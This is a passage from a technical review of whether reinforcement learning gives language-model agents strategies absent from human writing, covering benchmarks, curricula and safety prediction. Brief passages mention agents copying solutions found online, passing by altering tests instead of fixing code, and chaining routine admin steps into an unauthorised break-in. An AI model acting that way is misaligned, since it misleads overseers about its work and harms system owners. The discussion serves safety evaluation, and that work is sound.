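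*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. The study then trained a model on text with more of these behaviours, and reinforcement learning could build on them. The rarity of the behaviours in ordinary text supports the view that reinforcement learning rewards behaviour human text seldom shows. But reinforcement learning worked best when the model had already seen examples to amplify, as the selection view predicts.

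Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining collections contain almost no interactions between an agent and its tools. Part of the problem is that developers usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a repository or a build log can run to hundreds of thousands. A model could therefore be trained on every part of a long project history without having to predict a late step from an early one.

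Attempts to fill this gap show how much is missing. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) turned pull requests into simulated agent sessions, using each commit message as the reasoning behind the edit that followed. To make the sessions look like a real search, it had the simulated agent open irrelevant files and inserted remarks such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". *daVinci-Dev* used a language model to expand uninformative commit messages. Its 68.6 billion tokens of reconstructed histories still contained no real test failures, so it added 3.1 billion tokens from agents working in live environments.

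An experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests that natural records lack some of what a model can learn from recorded agent sessions. They gave a 30-billion-parameter model 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with and without such sessions, and then fine-tuned each version in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the model with no mid-training scored 59.7%. Pull requests, commit histories and other natural data raised this to 60.5%, and a mixture that also contained agent sessions raised it to 63.5%. The sessions accounted for most of the gain, though they made up only 10 to 15% of the mixture.

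Human text does contain some of this behaviour, however. Singhal and colleagues collected 12.1 million pull requests, some with review discussions and successive revisions, and 6.5 billion tokens of system and build logs, which record failures. People also post long threads in which they try one fix after another. A large model might assemble a working method from such fragments even if no single document contains all of it.

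Mid-training also complicates the argument, because the recorded sessions come from other models. Even if reinforcement learning only selects among habits learned from those sessions, the habits may be rare in human writing, so the safety inference can fail.

### States that no author described

Imitation works best in situations that the demonstrator reached. A mistake takes the imitator into less familiar situations, where it has fewer examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake, so a single error can ruin the rest of the attempt. Even if errors were independent, a model that got 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

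Language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The test was a simple task in which the model looked up numbers and kept a running total. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appeared in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and did not depend on size. This makes sense for a text predictor, since a document full of errors is likely to contain another.

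The effect disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Keeping only recent turns in the context also helped, while asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. These results support the claim that imitation gives poor guidance after a mistake, but they don't suggest that the fix must be unlike anything a person would do.

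Recovery is harder when a mistake goes unnoticed. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) introduced a test set for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its median error horizon, roughly the number of steps between making a mistake and dealing with it, is 17. Existing training data hardly covers such cases. GUI-Reflection, a collection made to teach recovery, has 8,640 attempts that average 3.8 steps, with artificial errors that the agent notices and fixes immediately.

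Models can also learn recovery by imitation. For *ReTerm* (2026), researchers had a teacher model take over a student model's failed terminal sessions and repair the damage, then trained the student to imitate about 10,000 successful repairs. Imitation can therefore teach a model to handle states that human authors never described, as long as some teacher can handle them. A laboratory that already has the strongest model has no stronger teacher to imitate, so it has to rely more on reward and feedback from the environment.

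### Pressures that human authors did not face

An agent's success can depend on satisfying an automatic grader, staying within a token budget, fitting its work into a limited context window and, in some systems, cooperating with copies of itself. People face milder versions of these conditions when they take exams, meet deadlines, rely on notes and work with colleagues, but nobody has taken a million exams from the same examiner or divided a job among copies of themselves with identical blind spots. Human writing might therefore contain few examples of strategies that suit an agent's conditions.

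An agent's habits can shift considerably after a small change in what training rewards. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve competition maths problems with a Python interpreter. The model tended to reason in prose and run code only near the end, so they slightly increased the advantage of correct answers that used code earlier. On the 2025 AIME, the first use of code moved from about 4,000 tokens into the answer to about 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median rose from 2 calls to 13, and a quarter of the attempts made more than 20. Accuracy hardly changed. Lin and Xu inspected many samples and found no code written only to collect the bonus.

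The researchers first added the bonus to the reward, and GRPO then compared each attempt with the others in its group. When every attempt in a group was correct, the credit for correctness cancelled out and only the timing of the code affected the advantage. About half of the correct answers received a negative advantage because they had run code later than average, and training became unstable. This unintended penalty came from the way GRPO calculates advantage, and it is hard to think of a human author who ever wrote under such a pressure.

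Agents also respond to graders in ways familiar from human behaviour. Singhal and colleagues filter their recorded sessions for attempts that found the solution in the project's history or on the internet. A student who finds the answer key does much the same. The argument is weakest here, because a new pressure can produce behaviour that people already show.

The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* makes the bolder claim that strong reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that earns reward, whether or not a human-like persona would do it. Its evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become less readable under heavy training. That would show a change in how the model works, but not necessarily in its goals or character. The post leaves open the question of when persona selection would be replaced by something else, and reports no experiment on it.

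### What the agent reads and what the grader rewards

Observations such as error messages can carry far more information than the reward, so counting only the reward's bits can understate how much information the environment provides. The model can also act on an observation during the attempt, while the reward affects only the update that follows.

Suppose a program has stopped working because the server it connects to was rebuilt and now requires a new, randomly generated identifier of eight hexadecimal digits. A model that had to write a repair without running anything would have to guess among about 4.3 billion possibilities. An agent can run the failing test, read in the log that the server expected 7f3a09c2, and copy this into the program so that the test passes.

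The log supplied 32 bits of information that the model could not have worked out by reasoning, while the pass or fail result at the end supplied at most one. The update then makes every action in the attempt more probable, including typing the identifier 7f3a09c2. The server in the next task has a different identifier, so typing that string again will not help. Over many such tasks, only running the test and reading the log continue to earn reward, so the model learns to look for the information it lacks. Any programmer would recognise this method, although the model could not have written the solution without the log.

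Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe the single-number reward as a bottleneck. A typical message from their programming environment reports a division by zero, along with the line number and the input that caused it. GRPO would reduce this to a failure and give every token in the program the same advantage. Their method uses the message in the update itself. After a failed attempt, the model rereads its own answer with the message in its context and recalculates the probability of each token. The advantage of a token $y_t$, for a question $x$ and feedback $f$, becomes

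$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the model gives a token 40% probability before the error appears in its context and 4% afterwards, the advantage is about −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely. The update barely changes tokens whose probability is about the same with the error in context.

On a set of competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It can also learn before the first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on questions the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving within 64 attempts, and it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. The limit of one bit per attempt therefore comes from a particular training method, and developers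 can use a different one.

The usefulness of the richer signal still depends heavily on what the model already knows. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) observes that a model can often correct a wrong answer after seeing a critique, and trains the model to give the better answer the first time. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states the assumption behind such methods, which is that the model must do at least as well with the feedback as without it. A model that cannot make sense of an error message will not learn much from it.

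### Whether tools enlarge what a model can produce

Lin and Xu also give a formal argument that tools enlarge what a model can do. They compare a model that only writes text, $q_{\text{text}}$, with the same model connected to a tool, $p_{\text{TIR}}$ (for tool-integrated reasoning). Their version of support, which they call empirical support, sets an explicit probability threshold $\varepsilon$:

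$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon \,\}$$

The proof imagines a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle. This is an idealised function that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input, and the same string whenever the input is repeated. The model with the tool can ask for the string. The other model has to guess it, and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. For a trajectory $y^*$ that contains the right string,

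$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{TIR}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

When $m$ is large, a wide range of values for $\varepsilon$ lies between the two probabilities, and with any of them only the model with the tool has $y^*$ in its empirical support. For the server's identifier in the debugging example, $m = 32$.

A second theorem, closer to how agents use tools in practice, covers problems that need no hidden information. Here a strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out within a budget of $B$ tokens. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas describing each check in prose would take many millions. For any fixed budget, some problem is large enough that the program fits but the prose version does not.

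Both theorems rest on generous assumptions. The model must already be reasonably likely to make the right tool call, and the budget limits tokens but not a program's running time, so a search that would take a thousand years counts as feasible. The first proof also has a gap. It shows that a model with a tool can give every text-only solution a probability above zero, but the theorem needs that probability to stay above $\varepsilon$. A model that nearly always called its tool could lose some of those solutions in practice.

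For the dispute about reinforcement learning, the important assumption is that the theorem compares the same language model with and without the tool. The proof involves no training, so the benefit comes from the tool, and an agent fresh from pretraining would get the same benefit if it knew how to call Python. Lin and Xu say that tools break the "invisible leash" on reinforcement learning, which is true if one compares the agent with a model that can only write. But a defender of the selection view would compare the trained agent with its starting model, using the same tools, and the theorem does not cover that comparison.

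The accompanying experiment has the same limitation. On 512 hard competition problems, the trained model with Python solved 82.0% within 256 attempts, while Qwen3-8B, without Python or the additional training, solved 68.4%. The trained model led at every number of attempts, unlike the models in the study by Yue and colleagues, and by about nine points even on the problems least suited to computation. Because the two models differed in both tools and training, we can't tell from these results how much each contributed. That would require testing the original Qwen3-8B with Python and 256 attempts.

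Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, external memory and interactive environments, each of which can return something that a model would have almost no chance of guessing. Unprecedented trajectories are therefore very common, since almost any session on a live system contains text that nobody has written before. We cannot infer from this whether the agent's way of working is also unprecedented.

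### Drift over successive updates

The selection view is persuasive largely because training can directly reinforce only what the model samples. This severely limits a single update. If a strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an attempt, a group of 64 attempts has about a 0.006% chance of containing it. But each update slightly changes the model that produces the next group, and these changes add up over a long run.

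Suppose a solution requires three habits: writing a script to reproduce the bug, keeping a file of results, and returning to an earlier version of the code when stuck. The starting model shows each habit in 1% of its attempts, independently of the others. The grader gives partial credit for each habit, and every update multiplies the odds of each habit by 1.3.

| Updates | Probability of each habit | Probability of all three together |
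|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 12% | 1 in 550 |
| 20 | 66% | 28% |
| 30 | 96% | 89% |

The complete strategy goes from almost impossible to routine in thirty updates, although each update reinforced only what the model had just done. A defender of the selection view could fairly reply that every habit was there from the beginning. The example is also conservative, because its list of habits never changes. In a real environment, an agent that has started keeping a file of results will come across its own notes when its context window fills up. It can then learn to write better notes, which it could hardly have done while such files were rare.

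Lin and Xu quote a theorem about the invisible leash, which holds that reinforcement learning cannot produce an output to which the starting model gave zero probability. This rules out no new behaviour, because a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero and so can in principle produce any text. A threshold such as one in a million would exclude many outputs, but as the table shows, a strategy can start below the threshold and end up well above it.

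Something very similar happens in real training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no solution in that form could have been in the pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, their 4-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it.

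They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Training with this reward alone stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward at that point, the success rate stayed below 1% for some 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the test puzzles in the family. Researchers who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn these puzzles.

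Drift needs a path along which each step earns more reward than the last, and often there isn't one. On a harder family of the same puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first helped, but only if they resembled the target puzzles. Practice at matching patterns in the tape prepared the model for the target puzzles, while practice at reading the colours as numbers did not, even though the two were about equally difficult. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports similar results on a graph-search task. Several methods designed to improve exploration or credit assignment failed completely when the model never succeeded, but mixing in easier examples got training started.

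The models' new abilities also stayed fairly close to their training tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with a single complication, such as a moving container or gravity. After training, the model could handle certain new combinations of these complications 60 to 70% of the time, up from almost never. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a particular starting position makes the motion repeat exactly.

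Most progress in ordinary training probably involves no such leap. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) found that most of the problems a model learned to solve in one attempt were ones it could already solve within 16. The puzzle results show that reinforcement learning can go well beyond what a starting model does in any practical number of attempts. But they come from single-turn tasks with unusually helpful partial credit, so they don't show how often this happens when training agents.

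### AlphaZero and the lack of self-play

The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. It started with only the rules and random moves, played against itself, and became stronger than the best existing programs. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can develop complex strategies that nobody demonstrated.

AlphaZero had exceptionally good conditions for learning, however. Every finished game had an exact result, so even games between very weak players provided a training signal. The opponent was always about as strong as the learner, which kept the difficulty right without anyone having to select tasks. AlphaZero also searched ahead before each move and trained its network to match the search results, so it could learn good moves to which the network had given a low probability.

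A language-model agent has few of these advantages. An agent that typed random characters into a terminal would never repair a program, so it has to start from pretraining, which gives it human habits. Most office work and software repair has no natural opponent. Tests are slower to run than the rules of chess are to apply, and much easier to exploit. The usual training methods also sample complete attempts without searching among alternatives at each step. Developers can get some of the benefits of self-play by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty and generating new environments automatically. This works best in coding, where results are easiest to check, and poorly for tasks whose results take months to appear.

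A system that starts from human examples can still move far from them. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move, known as move 37, that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times, and the move helped it win the game. AlphaGo is a closer parallel to today's agents than AlphaZero because it started from human examples, but it too had exact game results, self-play and search to move it away from human play.

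## What should count as a new behaviour

AlphaGo's move 37 was rare, but it was an ordinary legal move and so not new in itself. The plan behind it may have been new, and the game as a whole certainly was. In much of the dispute about reinforcement learning, people likewise accept the same measurements but judge novelty at different levels.

| Level | Example from software repair | Test for novelty |
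|---|---|---|
| Single action | Searching the project's history for a function's name | Put the starting model in the same situation and measure the probability it gives to the action |
| Exact trajectory | One complete record of a repair, word for word | Multiply the starting model's probabilities for every token the agent wrote |
| Strategy | Any repair that works by finding the change that introduced the bug | Sort many attempts by how they work, and compare how often each model uses the strategy |
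| Set of solvable problems | All the bugs an agent can repair within a fixed number of attempts | Give both models the same problems and the same number of attempts, and list the problems that only one of them solves |

A strategy here is a class of trajectories that work the same way. These tests compare an agent with its starting model. To find out whether a behaviour is new relative to human writing, researchers would have to search that writing for the action or strategy.

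A strict definition of "new" would include almost every long trajectory but hardly any single action. The important disagreements are about whether a model has learned new strategies and whether it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Twenty right steps in a row

Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and the starting model takes each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take about three million years on average. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of each step to 0.95, the chance of success becomes $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

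In any practical test, the trained model solves a problem that the starting model cannot. But some proponents of the selection view deny that the trained model has found a new solution pathway, because the starting model already took each step fairly often. Counting information gives them some support. If each step is a 20-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000, specifying all 20 steps takes about 6,600 bits. Raising the probability of each step from 0.1 to 0.95 accounts for only 65 of those bits.

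On the opposing view, the ability to carry out long plans reliably is what makes an agent a different kind of system. Nobody could expect the starting model to complete a 20-step task, or would need to worry about what it might do in 20 steps. The trained model finishes such a task about one time in three. Both sides accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether to judge single actions, as on the selection view, or the problems a model can solve.

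The per-step probabilities in the example also don't show whether the model already had a strategy. A model might know the whole plan but carry out each step correctly only a tenth of the time. Or it might have no plan and choose among ten plausible moves at each step, as a chess beginner might happen to pick a grandmaster's move a tenth of the time. The probability of each step is 0.1 in both cases. In the first, training improves the execution of a plan the model already had, while in the second it selects one sequence from $10^{20}$, which looks much more like learning a new strategy. It would help to check whether the starting model's failed attempts at least moved toward the solution.

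Real steps are not independent either. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, chained school word problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Their 3-billion-parameter starting model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues infer that long tasks need additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and write the probability of still being correct after step $j$ as

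$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

Here $p$ is the model's reliability on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is its reliability at whatever else step $j$ requires. Some of the shortfall could simply arise because chaining can put unusual numbers into an otherwise familiar problem. Still, the result suggests that training on long tasks can do more than improve the individual steps.

### Learning a task that the model never completes

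A $10^{-20}$ chance of success is a problem for both views. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail, and in any feasible training run, every attempt would fail. Training on this task alone, with a single reward at the end, would therefore never improve the model.

One solution is to train on shorter versions of the task first. The model initially completes a one-step version 10% of the time, which gives GRPO plenty of successes to reinforce. Once it takes that step correctly 95% of the time, it can complete a two-step version with probability $0.95 \times 0.1$, or 9.5%. Even when it is learning the last of 20 steps, its success rate is $0.95^{19} \times 0.1$, or about 3.8%, which is above the 2 to 3% that several developers told Barber and Denain they look for in a task. The model therefore makes 20 discoveries, each with an initial chance of at least a few per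 cent, rather than a single discovery with a chance of one in $10^{20}$.

Giving a small reward for each correct step before the first mistake has much the same effect on the full-length task. Motwani and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with task length if the only reward comes at the end. With gradually longer tasks, or with a reward at each step, it grows only in proportion to the length. But someone has to be able to shorten the task or score its parts.

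Training on easier tasks can help a model with a long task without anyone dividing the long task into parts. Reading a log or running a test is useful in many short tasks, so a model can improve at these steps there. If this training raised the probability of each of the 20 steps to 50%, the chance of completing the long task would be about one in a million. At 80%, it would be 1.2%, and a group of 64 attempts would have about an even chance of containing a success.

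Motwani and colleagues compared several of these approaches on their word problems, always rewarding only the final answer:

| Training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Gradually longer chains, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

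Gradually lengthening the chains worked best. A model trained with the same computing power on a random mixture of lengths from the start solved no chains of five. The gradually trained model also did better than the starting model on chains of six to eight, which were longer than any it had trained on, even when each model had 128 attempts.

Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of problem. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single word problems reduced it to 12.4%. Accuracy on geometry problems fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. Practice on easy cases can therefore help a model reach its first success on other problems, but it doesn't do so reliably.

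### Exact trajectories and strategies

The probability $10^{-20}$ in the example was informative because it covered every way of completing the task, whereas the probability of one exact trajectory tells us much less about whether a model can complete it. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens while repairing a bug, and its model gave those tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.7. The probability of that exact text is $0.7^{5000}$, or about $10^{-775}$. A model that repairs the bug nine times out of ten would still give each successful transcript a probability of roughly this size, because it could have chosen other words, file names or harmless extra commands at thousands of points.

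Small differences in probability per token also multiply into very large ones over a whole text. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured the probability a model gave to maths reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, before and after reinforcement learning. On olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, which makes a 1,000-token text about $10^{42}$ times as probable. We can't tell from either figure whether the model's method changed.

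To judge a strategy $S$, one has to add up the probabilities of all the trajectories that carry it out:

$$P(S \mid x) = \sum_{\tau \in S} \pi(\tau \mid x)$$

Nobody can list all these trajectories, but sampling can estimate their total probability. If 300 of 1,000 attempts use the strategy, its probability is about 30%, however improbable each attempt was. If none do, its probability is unlikely to be above 0.3%, although it could be far lower. Wu and colleagues treat solvable problems the same way, adding up the probability of every correct answer to a question. Lin and Xu's definition of support instead sets a threshold for each exact output. With a threshold of one in a million, almost no text of 5,000 tokens would be in any model's support.

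A trajectory in a multi-step environment also includes text the model did not write, such as error messages with random identifiers. A fair comparison therefore counts only the probabilities of the model's own actions, given what it had already read.

It is difficult to decide which trajectories count as the same behaviour. "Repairs the bug" is too broad, because it covers both a careful diagnosis and a solution copied from the internet, while "writes a script named test1" is too narrow. It often helps to ask which changes to the environment would make an attempt fail. Cutting the network connection would stop an agent that copies the solution but not one that diagnoses the fault, so the two use different strategies even if they submit identical code.

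In artificial tasks, researchers can sort solutions more exactly. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of operations. For example, $(3+5)\times(7-2)$ splits the work evenly between two parts, whereas $3+(5\times(7-2))$ puts most of it on the right. During reinforcement learning, models began to succeed with tree shapes they had not seen in training, which suggests that they were reusing parts of earlier solutions. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with right-heavy ones. Pass@k alone would not have shown this, because it measures only whether a model reached the target.

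*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* goes further by controlling the pretraining data as well. The researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final answer. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Its written work showed that it first got better at the simple steps, then discovered procedures that combined several steps into one, and reused them. This is good evidence of new strategies built from existing skills, though in a very simple setting.

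### ProRL and the set of solvable problems

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to keep it exploring. They report many tasks that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made, and that the trained model solved every time.

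The graphs stop at 256 attempts for the original model, so a success rate of one in 100,000 would usually have looked like zero. The 20-step example also raises the possibility that training only made a long series of familiar steps more reliable, even if the original model had no practical chance of success.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested *ProRL*'s published models with many more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model. With 2,048 attempts, both answered all of them. The original model eventually caught up on nine tasks in all. On three others, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. These were boxnet (a planning puzzle), a one-dimensional pattern puzzle and another graph-colouring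 task.

Across 3,404 questions in maths, science, coding and other subjects, the later of the two *ProRL* models solved 48 that the original model had not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may appear solvable in one test and not in the next. The automatic graders could also have accepted some wrong solutions, which is more likely over thousands of attempts. But the overall result is close to what Yue and colleagues found, with a few exceptions that more sampling did not remove.

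The "base" model in this comparison was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement learning. It may have learned to solve some problems through that imitation rather than through pretraining on human text, so the comparison provides little evidence for or against the stronger version of the reselection claim.

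### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They gave meaningless names to 25 functions that change a string of letters, so that the model could not work out what a function did from its name or recall it from pretraining. One function removes vowels, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to the end. Applying them in that order to "banana" gives "bnn" and then "bnnnnb".

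Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems that each used one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so it had to learn what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only the names and practised combining functions from one group. The researchers rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty. They tested the model on combinations of functions from another group, which it had learned only individually.

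Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25%, and on three or more functions it was close to zero. Training on pairs also raised accuracy on longer combinations, from about 5% to 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four, although the model had never trained on combinations that long.

The training method also mattered. After fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, the model reached only 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on three functions, compared with 64% and 27% after reinforcement learning. Both methods used the model's own attempts, so access to successful examples doesn't explain the difference.

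With more attempts per problem, the starting model caught up with the trained model on problems with one or two functions, much as in the study by Yue and colleagues. It fell further behind on harder combinations. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts, so it had little need to learn anything new from reinforcement learning. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can also hide gains on the hard ones.

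The model's mistakes also changed, which suggests that its strategy changed as well as its score. On problems that combined three functions, more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the combination, for example by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes came from getting an individual function wrong while handling the combination correctly.

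The new ability carried over to Countdown, on which the model had no reinforcement learning. If the model had first learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning, its accuracy on problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked those basics failed completely.

The model therefore learned to combine skills only when it already knew the individual functions, practised on combinations, and learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitating its own successes. Other studies support the need for practice on combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training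 on individual skills doesn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks. The paper applies this finding to tool-using agents, whose main difficulty is often using the result of one call to choose the next.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result from training models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains. Otherwise it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. The result may differ from that of the string experiment because Yuan and colleagues started training with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, while a model that starts with three-part chains may never earn a reward.

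Two facts weaken the string experiment as evidence of a new behaviour. First, Llama had certainly seen nested functions in code and mathematics, so the idea of composition was not new to it. Second, every example in the first stage of training used exactly one function, which could have taught the model to ignore any others. Reinforcement learning might have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Even so, the model learned to do reliably what its starting model hardly ever did, and it did so with functions it had never practised combining.

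### Predicting capability and predicting safety

The most useful level for predicting what an agent can do in practice is the set of problems it solves within a realistic number of attempts. A hundred attempts are useful if a test can pick out the successful one and the failures do no harm, but an agent that changes a company's live database may get only one attempt. By this standard, raising the probability of success on each of 20 steps from 0.1 to 0.95 is an enormous gain in capability, whether or not it creates a new pathway. Success over thousands of attempts still helps predict the results of future training, because further reinforcement learning can probably make a model reliably solve a problem that it now solves once in 1,000 attempts.

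For predicting safety, an agent's strategy matters more than which problems it solves. Two agents may solve the same problems, one by repairing the code and the other by altering the tests. Looking at individual actions doesn't help much either. System administrators read configuration files, use stored passwords and connect to other machines every day, but an agent that does these things in sequence without permission is breaking into a system. Human writing describes both the individual steps and this kind of break-in. But a starting model that almost never completed the sequence would have passed a safety test for it, and separate tests of each step would have found nothing alarming.

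Inferring that an agent is safe therefore requires that the strategies it relies on, and not just their components, resemble ones people have described. Evaluators must also be able to recognise those strategies when the agent uses them. Both requirements are harder to meet because a few dozen ordinary skills can combine in more ways than anyone could test. A model that learned to combine string functions also got better at combining numbers, so practice in one environment may make unfamiliar combinations more likely in another.

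## Whether trained agents solve tasks the starting model cannot

Yue and colleagues found that the base models they tested could, with enough attempts, solve nearly every maths problem that the trained versions could. Researchers have since made the same comparison for agents that search, write code and play games over many steps. Two studies from 2026 conclude that reinforcement learning does enlarge the set of problems such agents can solve. Their results support this conclusion, but neither study rules out that the starting model would catch up with more attempts.

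### More attempts or more steps

An agent can fail because it had too few attempts or because each attempt was too short. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASS@(k,T) to separate these causes. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use at most $T$ rounds of interaction with the environment. The paper estimates it the same way as pass@k, using attempts made under the limit $T$. When $T$ is zero, the model has to answer without tools, and PASS@(k,T) is the same as pass@k.

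One example is the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent that may search only once can find the film's page, which names the director. It needs a second search to find the director's nationality, and it can't write that query until it knows the name. Even a thousand attempts with one search each would only keep finding the film's page, but an agent that can search twice in a single attempt can answer the question.

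In practice, a model can sometimes recall or guess the missing information. Zhai and colleagues gave their starting model 64 attempts at each of 100 such two-hop questions. It answered 3 with no searches, 67 with one, 76 with two and 77 with five. Each question came with only ten paragraphs, so a search using the question's words probably often found the second paragraph directly. The second search was necessary for far fewer questions than the example suggests.

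More steps can also make an agent worse. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) never falls as $T$ rises, assuming that an agent doesn't use rounds it doesn't need. But on questions that compare two things, their starting model's single-attempt success rate fell from 31.6% with two searches allowed to 18.6% with five. The larger allowance must have changed the model's behaviour, perhaps because it kept searching when it should have answered. After reinforcement learning, the rate barely fell, from 29.9% to 27.8%. The trained model had no advantage at two searches, so its advantage at five came from avoiding most of the drop.

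### Training on 200 search questions

Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from two Wikipedia articles. The model had one tool, which returned the best match among the ten paragraphs. Half the questions were two-hop, and half were comparisons, for which the agent could write both queries at the start. The reward was 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 1,000 updates with a KL penalty.

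A second copy of the model learned by imitating one worked solution to each of the same 200 questions. The researchers then tested all three models on 100 new questions of each kind and on 100 maths problems without the search tool. A problem counts as solved in the table if the model got it right at least once in 64 attempts. On the HotPotQA questions, the model could make up to five searches per attempt.

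| Test problems | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the two-hop questions that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. Their evidence is five gains and one loss. If training made no difference to which problems are solvable, each of these six changes would be equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, a sign test gives about a 22% chance of a split at least this uneven, which is too high to rule out chance as the explanation.

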